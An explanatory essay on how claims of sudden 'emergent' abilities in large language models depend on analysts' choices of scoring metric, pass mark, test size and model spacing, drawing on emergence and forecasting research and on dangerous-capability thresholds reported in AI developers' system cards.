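# How far claims of sudden AI capability gains depend on the analyst's choices

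## What a claim of sudden emergence says

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often train these models in families, with one design at several sizes. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. To see how scale affects performance, a researcher can give every model in a family the same test and plot the scores. The resulting capability curve shows measured performance on the vertical axis and model size, training compute, loss (the model's average error at predicting text) or release date on the horizontal axis.

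Models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its loss on some evaluations, as Wei notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Scores on particular tasks can be much harder to predict, and these cases are usually called emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. They add that performance on such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, compared definitions of emergence and found this one the most used in the academic literature.

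One of the original examples comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to catch models repeating false beliefs that some people hold. In the multiple-choice version, each question has between 2 and 13 options, and random guessing would get 22.6% right. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Gopher family, gives scores for three model sizes, each shown ten sample questions with answers before the real one. The 1.4-billion-parameter model got 22.0% and the 7.1-billion model 22.9%, both about what guessing would get, while the 280-billion model got 43.7%.

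The size of that jump depends heavily on the ten samples. The Gopher team also asked the same three models the questions in three other ways.

| How the team put the question | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B | Rise from 7.1B to 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA's original prompt, options hidden | 22.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 2.0 points |
| Gopher team's prompt, options hidden | 20.4% | 21.5% | 25.3% | 3.8 points |
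| Gopher team's prompt, options shown | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% | 6.5 points |
| Options shown, plus ten samples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% | 20.8 points |

The largest model does best in every row, so scale did help. The top row alone shows a gentle slope, and only the bottom row matches the textbook picture of emergence. The bottom row is still a finding about scale in its own right, because the samples added 14 points to the largest model's score and almost nothing to the others. But it is a finding about learning from examples at least as much as about truthfulness.

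### Sharpness and unpredictability

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which attributes most reported jumps to the choice of metric, splits the definition of emergence into two properties. Sharpness means that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. Unpredictability means that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale this would happen. Later writers have tended to keep only sharpness. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that most of the roughly 100 papers in one survey equate emergence with discontinuous appearance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold.

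A sharp jump in a benchmark curve can be perfectly predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest construction, a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and a benchmark that reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the hidden score is 40, 50 and 60 for models trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations, and the threshold is 75. All three models fail the benchmark, and larger models will also fail until compute reaches about 3 × 10^23 operations, when the result changes to a pass. Anyone with access to the hidden score could have predicted that point from the three small models.

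Unpredictability without sharpness is just as possible. TruthfulQA's makers first found that larger models gave more false answers, so the trend pointed down. The later results that *TruthfulQA* (2021) records show a return to positive scaling at the largest sizes in three model families, Gopher among them. A forecaster who had extended the original line would have got the direction wrong, however gently the new scores rose. (The families differ in their training data, so this is not a clean test of a single curve.)

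Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a similar case. GPT-3 performed at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change. The forecast that scale would not be enough was wrong, and it would have been wrong whether performance rose steeply or slowly.

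Wei rests the case on this half of the definition, unpredictability. Wei grants that testing models at closely enough spaced sizes might well produce a smooth curve, but replies that the small models' scores would still be flat, so nobody could extrapolate the rise from them. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a related point to Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that finding a smoother metric does not help anyone predict when an abrupt improvement will come or which metrics will show it. Evidence of smoothness therefore rebuts the claim that gains are sharp, but they may still be unpredictable.

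### Jumps, kinks and crossings

The word "sudden" also covers three different patterns in the data. A jump is a large change in level between neighbouring points on a capability curve. Scores of 10, 12, 14, 34 and 36 for successive models contain a jump, even though the slope is the same before and after. A kink is a change in slope. In scores of 10, 12, 14, 20 and 26, the gain from one model to the next triples after the third model and stays at that size. A crossing occurs when scores pass a threshold that the analyst has set. Scores of 42, 45, 48, 51 and 54 cross a threshold of 50 without a jump or a kink.

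Gopher's result on TruthfulQA is an example of a claimed jump. The best-known claim of a kink is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises METR's results as a doubling of that length about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024. An announcement that models now outscore PhD-level experts on a science test is a claim of a crossing. Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this pattern to an athlete in training, whose jump height grows smoothly while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

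Jumps, kinks and crossings each call for different evidence. To check a jump, an analyst would test models between the ones on either side of it. Checking a kink requires several data points on both sides of the bend and a vertical scale whose units mean the same thing throughout. Checking a crossing means asking why the threshold was set where it was.

### What rescaling the vertical axis can change

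Five imaginary models, A to E, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, must produce an answer ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that errors are independent. If p is the chance of getting one token right, their formulas give p^10 as the chance of getting the whole answer right and 10(1 − p) as the expected number of wrong tokens.

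| Model | One token right | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.056 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.197 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

Single-token accuracy rises most between B and C, by 15 points, and then by 10 points at each of the next two steps, so progress seems to be slowing. Whole-answer accuracy rises by 5, 14 and 40 points over the same steps, and about two thirds of the entire rise comes with model E. The models and their outputs are identical in both columns. Counting wrong tokens instead of right ones turns the single-token curve upside down but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, because the conversion is linear. Plotting whole-answer accuracy on a logarithmic axis makes progress seem to slow again, because the axis shows ratios, and the improvements are ninefold, then three and a half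 times, then threefold. An analyst can therefore change the steepness, curvature and relative size of gaps more or less at will by rescaling the scores.

Other features stay the same under any continuous rescaling that preserves order, meaning that higher scores stay higher and ties stay ties. E remains ahead of D, and A and B remain level, which is why a flat stretch is stronger evidence than a steep one. However, a rescaling can compress a real slope until it looks flat. If model B had scored 0.65 per token, its chance of a complete answer would have been 0.013 against A's 0.006, a difference too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 1.

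If the underlying curve jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, the rescaled curve also jumps at the same place. A continuous rescaling cannot add a jump where there was none, but a pass mark can, because it is itself discontinuous. With a pass mark of 0.9 per token, the five models score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Claims about jumps and kinks therefore depend on the vertical scale, because both compare the sizes of gaps. A claim about a crossing depends instead on where the analyst places the mark. Changing the scale doesn't affect it, because if D is past the mark in one column, it is past the converted mark in the others.

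No finite set of models can show a true break, because one can always draw a continuous curve through the points. The data can show a large gap in performance between models of neighbouring sizes, but the gap depends partly on how far apart those sizes are. The Gopher family has no member between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a fortyfold difference. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion. Zhao treats the break as a property of an idealised curve that ever larger models approach, while the curve for any finite model can be smooth. On that view, the useful quantities to estimate are the width of the transition and how fast it narrows as models grow.

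### The analyst's choices

Zhao defines a measured ability as the average of a scoring function over a distribution of questions, for each model in a sequence. The scoring function, the questions and the model sequence are all part of the definition, so a claim of emergence that omits one of them is incomplete. In practice there are more decisions than these. An analyst choice is any decision about scoring, selection or summary that could defensibly have gone another way, and they come up in roughly this order:

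1. How to ask each question and score each answer. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, while other metrics give partial credit. The prompt belongs here too, as the four rows of Gopher results illustrate.
2. Where to put the pass mark, if the result is to be a pass or a fail.
3. Which questions to include and how many. The number limits the test's resolution, the smallest difference in performance that it can detect.
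4. Which models to compare, from one family or several, and how closely spaced.
5. What to put on the horizontal axis. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, took about as much training compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Wei and colleagues list both as rising above chance at the same compute, but at 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla and 280 billion for Gopher.
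6. How to average over questions, skills and repeated training runs.
7. How to summarise the points: which curve to fit, where to place a breakpoint, which single number to quote. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future, where METR's own exponential gives ever faster growth.

Choices can also change partway along a curve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that evaluation protocols had changed. A line drawn across several years may therefore join points measured under different rules. One proposed remedy, multiverse analysis, is to run and report every defensible combination of choices.

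### Why suddenness matters for safety

The worry is that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability that tests on its predecessors showed no sign of. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the policy argument to a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. They saw unpredictable capabilities as a problem for deployment and governance, and a more serious one if those capabilities included deception.

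The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official statement of the claim. It drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report says that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Governments and companies therefore cannot easily anticipate when a system will acquire a strategically important ability, which makes planning hard. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are and do not yet know whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast.

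Their example is the addition of large numbers, where performance rose sharply once users prompted models to work step by step. This seems an awkward illustration of what scale does, since the change was in the prompt. It may better illustrate the safety problem, because a model already in use can have an ability like this that nobody notices until somebody finds the right prompt.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion. It leaves open whether abilities appear suddenly, but argues that the overall trend is steady enough for institutions to plan around. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they bear on different decisions. A university deciding how to train researchers can reasonably rely on the overall trend. But an official who must judge whether the next model could help a novice make a biological weapon needs a forecast of that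 particular ability, and the overall trend is little help in making one.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers may either underestimate capabilities that emerge fast or overreact to advances that never translate into practical use. Someone reading a steep curve can make either mistake, by preparing for a sudden gain that is only a product of the scoring rule or by dismissing a real one as an artefact. For planning, unpredictability is probably a more serious problem than suddenness, the other half of the definition. A steep rise at a scale known in advance leaves time to put safeguards in place. If nobody forecast a gradual rise, evaluators can still catch it in time, provided they test often and successive models are not too far apart.

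## How the scoring metric can create or remove a jump

The ten-token example took each model's chance of getting one token right as given. Schaeffer and colleagues derive that chance from the loss, which gives them a formula running all the way from model size to test score. They start from an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. Within a model family, loss tends to fall as a power law, meaning that each doubling of size cuts it by the same proportion. For a model with N parameters,

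loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right:

p = exp(−loss)

The formulas from the ten-token example then apply. For an answer of L tokens with independent errors, the expected exact-match score is about p^L and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p).

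The table works this out for five-token answers. The size column assumes an exponent α of −0.5, purely for illustration.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | One token right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 520 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Equal gains in p again produce unequal gains in exact match, which rises 14 points from the first row to the second and 42 from the second to the third.

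The size column also shows that the metric alone does not produce a sharp jump. Combining the formulas gives an exact-match score of exp(−L × loss). For the score to climb from 10% to 90%, loss must fall about 22-fold, whatever the answer length, which at this exponent requires a model nearly 480 times larger. On the usual logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Reaching the same score on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer takes 25 times as many parameters.

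Answer length changes which part of the curve the tested models cover. On one-token answers, they may all fall on the upper half. On five-token answers, some fall on the long, low part of the curve, which looks like zero on most charts. A jump between neighbouring models also requires that the models differ greatly in size or that the test be too small to detect these low scores, and Schaeffer and colleagues name both as contributing causes. The two largest versions of GPT-3 in their experiments have 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. At an exponent of −0.5, that gap could raise exact match from 10% to 64% between one model and the next.

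Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps differently, through a threshold in the score. The usual score, which Schaeffer and colleagues call multiple choice grade, is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. If four models give the right option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55, their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, the squared distance between the probability and 1, fall gradually, from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The grade is therefore discontinuous on a single question, but the average over many questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size.

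### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the independence assumption is false, but defend it by arguing that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Even without independence, the chance of a flawless answer is the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given a correct first, and so on. If each of those chances equals p, the product for L tokens is p^L. The number of wrong tokens also depends on how the model behaves after it makes a mistake.

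Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured models' accuracy both on a single step and over many steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn named a word whose number the model had to look up and add to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. The accuracy of the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

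The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a p^L calculated from first-step accuracy would be too high. When they inserted mistakes into the record, accuracy fell further. This further drop cannot lower exact match, because an answer containing a mistake has already failed, but it does increase the number of wrong tokens. Models that reason at length before answering showed little of this further drop.

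The two metrics can also diverge when errors cluster. Suppose a model averages half a wrong token per five-token answer, as in the third row of the table. It gets 59% of answers entirely right if the errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same tenth of the answers, and 50% if every other answer contains one error. So a smooth curve for wrong tokens doesn't guarantee that exact match follows the p^L curve. In principle, a model family's errors could begin to cluster, producing a real gain in flawless answers that the partial-credit score would not show at all.

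### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Some of the best-known reports of emergence involve arithmetic. They came partly from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with contributions from about 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine reports that in these tests GPT-3 seemed to become able to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model family, at 68 billion.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from four models of the GPT-3 family on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this metric, performance improved steadily with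 model size. The distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as L(1 − p) implies.

Their second test kept exact match and enlarged the set of questions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and a reader of the chart will conclude that it cannot do the task. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This result seems more damaging to the claim of emergence than the first, because it doesn't ask anyone to accept a different metric. Wei's case rests on flat scores among small models, and on these two tasks the scores were low but not flat. (With only four models, and a 26-fold gap before the last, "smooth" is still a judgement made by eye.)

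Wei objects to giving partial credit at all. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but rewarding it does little to test whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning partial credit would be arbitrary. Benchmarks also influence what researchers try to improve, so Wei wants them to measure the behaviour people care about. The objection is somewhat stronger for edit distance. If the right answer is 378, the metric scores 379 and 478 equally because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 100.

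Wei seems right about what to measure when the question is whether a system is useful or dangerous, since a program that almost compiles is no use. Sinha and colleagues make a related point about long tasks. If every step has the same, independent chance of success, raising that chance from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing, from about 69 to 138. A gain that looks trivial on a short test may therefore matter a great deal in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds of its own.

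But this objection doesn't refute their main claim, which is about why the curve is steep. If exact match rises sharply because per-token accuracy has gradually risen from 0.7 to 0.9, the model suddenly becomes more useful to users even though it has changed only gradually. An account of what happened inside the model must include the gradual change, but a decision about whether to release it may depend on the sudden gain in usefulness.

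### BIG-Bench, LaMDA and vision models

Two arithmetic tasks are a small sample, so Schaeffer and colleagues also looked across the whole of BIG-Bench. Emergence should appear under any reasonable metric if it comes from a model family's ability at a task, but under only a few if it comes from the metric. BIG-Bench's tasks use 39 preferred metrics. An automatic score for sudden jumps flagged possible emergence under at most five of them, and a list that Wei had annotated by hand showed it under four. Multiple choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the hand-annotated cases.

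That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. If a metric is used on most tasks, it will also be used on most of the emergent ones, whatever the cause of the emergence. It helps the argument that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, because a jump under exact match could also have appeared under another metric. But the comparison is between groups of curves, so it cannot show what caused the jump in any particular curve.

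The LaMDA test does hold the task and the model family fixed. LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so the team picked tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple choice grade and re-scored the same outputs with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear. Wei gives counterexamples from other tasks. On one, which asks for text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve itself bends sharply, and on another, several partial-credit metrics rise at the same threshold as exact match.

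In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues applied the argument in reverse by trying to create abrupt gains in computer vision, where, to their knowledge, nobody had reported any.

- They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then shot up.
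- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but the share of short series with every character right showed a jump.
- They did much the same with small convolutional networks reading handwritten digits, and note that the effect is strongest when the tested sizes are far apart.

These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce the sudden jump usually called emergence. They cannot show that it did so in language models, because a real jump in ability would look the same on the chart. Showing that requires re-scoring the models' actual outputs. The paper does this for only two arithmetic tasks and a handful of LaMDA tasks, because outsiders had no access to the outputs of PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

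Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, some curves will appear to jump by chance. They estimate about a million combinations, although the factors they list multiply to only 88,000. Even with 88,000, if one curve in ten thousand jumped by chance, there would be eight or nine spurious cases. The risk is greatest when researchers search the benchmark for striking curves and publish those.

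Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion slightly between versions of their paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. In both versions, they said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Later work better supports the milder wording. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

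### Can a smoother metric forecast the jump?

Choosing a smoother metric after seeing the results doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rise. Edit distance and the Brier score were not invented to remove apparent emergence, and BIG-Bench already used the Brier score. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored answers they already had. They predicted how scores would fall as answers got longer, but did not forecast a large model's score from smaller models' scores.

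Wei argued in 2023 that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about. For example, they could extrapolate the loss of small models to a large one, then convert the predicted loss into exact match. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, and contrasted GPT-4's loss, which was predictable, with behaviours that are hard to predict even from models with half the compute.

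Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tried almost exactly this procedure in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the accuracy of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the larger two. They first predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the true accuracy. The average error across all eight tests was about 4 points.

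Bhagia and colleagues' success at forecasting depended partly on how they posed the questions. They had the models score the text of each option separately and took the most likely option as the answer. The more familiar format lists all the options in the prompt and asks for a letter. They note that models can't handle this format until they have several billion parameters, so all 16 small models would have scored near chance. They call accuracy in the letter format harder to extrapolate and leave it to future work. The knowledge was therefore much easier to forecast in the format that let small models show it.

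Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Here A and α are positive constants for each test, and the formula applies after a correction for guessing. The p^L argument implies this shape, because the negative logarithm of p^L is L times the loss, and the loss follows a power law. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted, and offer no mechanism. Many of their twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice, where p^L doesn't apply, so the formula's agreement with the p^L argument may be partly a coincidence. The forecasts were still good. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any used in the fit, the average error was 2 points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics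 problems, was 5.6.

The two teams disagree about whether to predict benchmark scores directly from compute or through an intermediate loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that going through the loss tripled the relative error, while Bhagia and colleagues' one-step forecasts, which used a different formula, missed by more than 30 points on average. Someone who read only one of these papers could conclude that predicting scores from compute is easy or nearly impossible, depending on which paper it was.

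Neither result quite answers Wei. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation becomes reliable only past a compute threshold that varies by task. They can therefore forecast how a score will grow once it starts rising, but the safety worry is mostly about when it will start. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 comes closer. By Krajewski and colleagues' account, OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A logarithm keeps differences between very low pass rates visible, which is consistent with what the enlarged arithmetic test showed. OpenAI also noted that performance on some individual problems got worse with scale before it improved.

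These successes come from benchmarks that the researchers selected, and Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests as too noisy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted an earlier study's 46 tasks by how accuracy changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, accuracy was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, moved up and down, or stayed flat until a late breakthrough. The pattern also depended on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training data.

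### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are much harder to predict than loss. To find out why, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation from loss to score, question by question, for five model families on a dozen well-known benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model might have written. This is converted to an ordinary probability, then to the right answer's share of the probability on the listed options alone, and finally to accuracy or the Brier score.

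At each stage the team measured how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only 40% did once the score also took into account the other listed answers. Switching to the Brier score then made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

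Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. Loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would not show which case holds. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options. Summed over all four options, it is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

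Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong answers could vary by several orders of magnitude. They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out in an average, and suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question. A continuous metric can therefore remove the jump caused by scoring only the model's top choice, yet remain unpredictable because it depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong answers. This qualifies the previous year's paper, which gave the Brier score as an example of a metric that makes progress smooth and predictable.

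Bhagia and colleagues came close to testing whether that would help. Besides the loss on correct answers, they tried a loss that also accounts for incorrect ones. The table gives the relative error of their accuracy forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Loss on right answer only | Loss including wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a scene) | 2.5% | 10.5% |
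| ARC-Easy (simpler science questions) | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| OpenBookQA (500 science questions) | 7.8% | 0.2% |

Including the wrong answers helped on several smaller tests but made results much worse on the two largest, which Bhagia and colleagues consider the most trustworthy. This is some evidence against the 2024 proposal, but not a fair test of it, because Bhagia and colleagues averaged over questions and the proposal is to model each one separately. Krajewski and colleagues found that average log-probability, loss and Brier score all tracked average accuracy closely. Wrong answers may therefore do less harm to the average on a popular benchmark than to individual questions, at least among models with the same training recipe.

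The wrong-option account could explain Lourie and colleagues' CommonsenseQA result, because one of the two studies offered fewer answer choices. But the studies also differed in model architecture and question format, so the number of choices may not have affected the result.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, whose differences an average would hide. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, against 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data, and it does not use separate trends for the wrong options. But because it extrapolates from observed accuracy, it has little information to use while a model's score is still at chance.

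## Pass marks, small test sets and gaps between models

Even with a smooth metric, the analyst's choice of what counts as success, how many questions to ask or which models to test can make steady progress look sudden.

### Pass marks

Zhao's simplest construction gives each model one hidden score, but in practice a model's score varies from run to run. An analyst who sets a pass mark t therefore reports the share of runs in which the score Z exceeds it, P(Z > t). The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve whose average rises by 0.05 with each new model.

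| Average score | Share above 0.80 (standard deviation 0.05) | Share above 0.90 (standard deviation 0.05) | Share above 0.80 (standard deviation 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 50% | over 99.9% |

The share rises more steeply when the models are more consistent. In the last column, it goes from almost zero to almost 100% in two steps. Raising the pass mark from 0.80 to 0.90 delays the 50% point by two models, so if a developer releases two models a year, the ability seems to arrive a year later.

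Anthropic publishes a system card with test results for each major Claude model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes two long-form virology tasks, in which an AI agent has to design the end-to-end process of acquiring a dangerous virus, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. On the first task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79. On the second, they scored 0.94 and 0.91. Mythos Preview therefore crossed the threshold on the first task with a gain of 0.02, but its larger gain of 0.03 on the second crossed no threshold because both models scored above 0.80.

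Two earlier models had already scored above the threshold on the first task. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives scores of 0.89 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.845 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81. Comparing only the last two could suggest that the ability arrived in April 2026. It seems unlikely that the ability was lost and then regained, so differences of a few hundredths probably owe a good deal to noise or test conditions. Anthropic also treated the differences as small, describing Opus 4.6's score as "at" the threshold and Mythos Preview's lead as narrow.

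The written results for Mythos Preview give neither a margin of error nor the number of runs for these two tasks. Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions saved during training), with and without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Opus 4.6's 0.79 was also a maximum, a "max of 5". The highest score tends to rise with the number of runs. If single runs averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five would average 0.81 and the best of ten 0.83. The highest scores of two equally able models, each run five times, would differ by more than 0.02 more than half the time.

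Anthropic reports the highest score to estimate the ceiling of what a model can do, which is reasonable for a safety test. But for a set of creative biology questions in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, it preferred the average because an attacker would have no way of knowing which answers were right. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, give or take 0.08, but reached 0.79 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. The test had no clear pass mark, but if it had been 0.6, the model would have failed on its average and passed on its best answers.

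Developers can also change a pass mark between models. In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs used a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the protocol for 18 possible critical failures. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered in advance that an average below 4.5 failures, or a score more than twice that of a group without the model, would be an important signal. The group using Opus 4.5 came close to the second mark, scoring 1.97 times as high as the group without it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tightened the failure mark to 1.8, saying this better represented the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. The group using Mythos Preview then averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old mark but was well short of the new one.

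Anthropic had warned that it might revise the pass mark, and it published the change before the Mythos Preview result, so there is no sign that it changed the mark to keep a model from passing. The new mark may well be better, since a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure. Still, whether this ability arrived with Mythos Preview depends entirely on which mark the analyst uses.

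More runs would help to show whether Mythos Preview's typical score on the first virology task is above 0.80, but not whether 0.80 is the right mark. They would also make the crossing look more abrupt, because an average of many runs varies less than a single run, as in the last column of the table. It would help to publish the score alongside the verdict, with the score's margin of error and distance from the mark. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, for example, the mark is the average score of human experts, 0.221. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.397 and Mythos Preview 0.574, so noise could not plausibly change the verdict for either.

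A second pass mark can also make the conclusion change less abruptly as scores rise. In the Opus 4.6 card, a virology score below 50% counts as reassuring, one above 80% counts as evidence of the dangerous capability, and anything in between, such as 79%, means more testing is needed.

### Small test sets

A model with a true accuracy of 0.2% has about a 67% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test (0.998^200), but about a 1 in 22,000 chance on a 5,000-question test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 1.5% on 200 questions and up to about 0.06% on 5,000.

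Suppose accuracy triples with each model in a family, from 0.2% to 0.6%, 1.8%, 5.4% and 16.2%. On a 200-question test, the expected numbers of correct answers are 0.4, 1.2, 3.6, 10.8 and 32.4. Although accuracy grows by the same factor each time, the first three models will look much the same on most charts, and the last will seem to have jumped.

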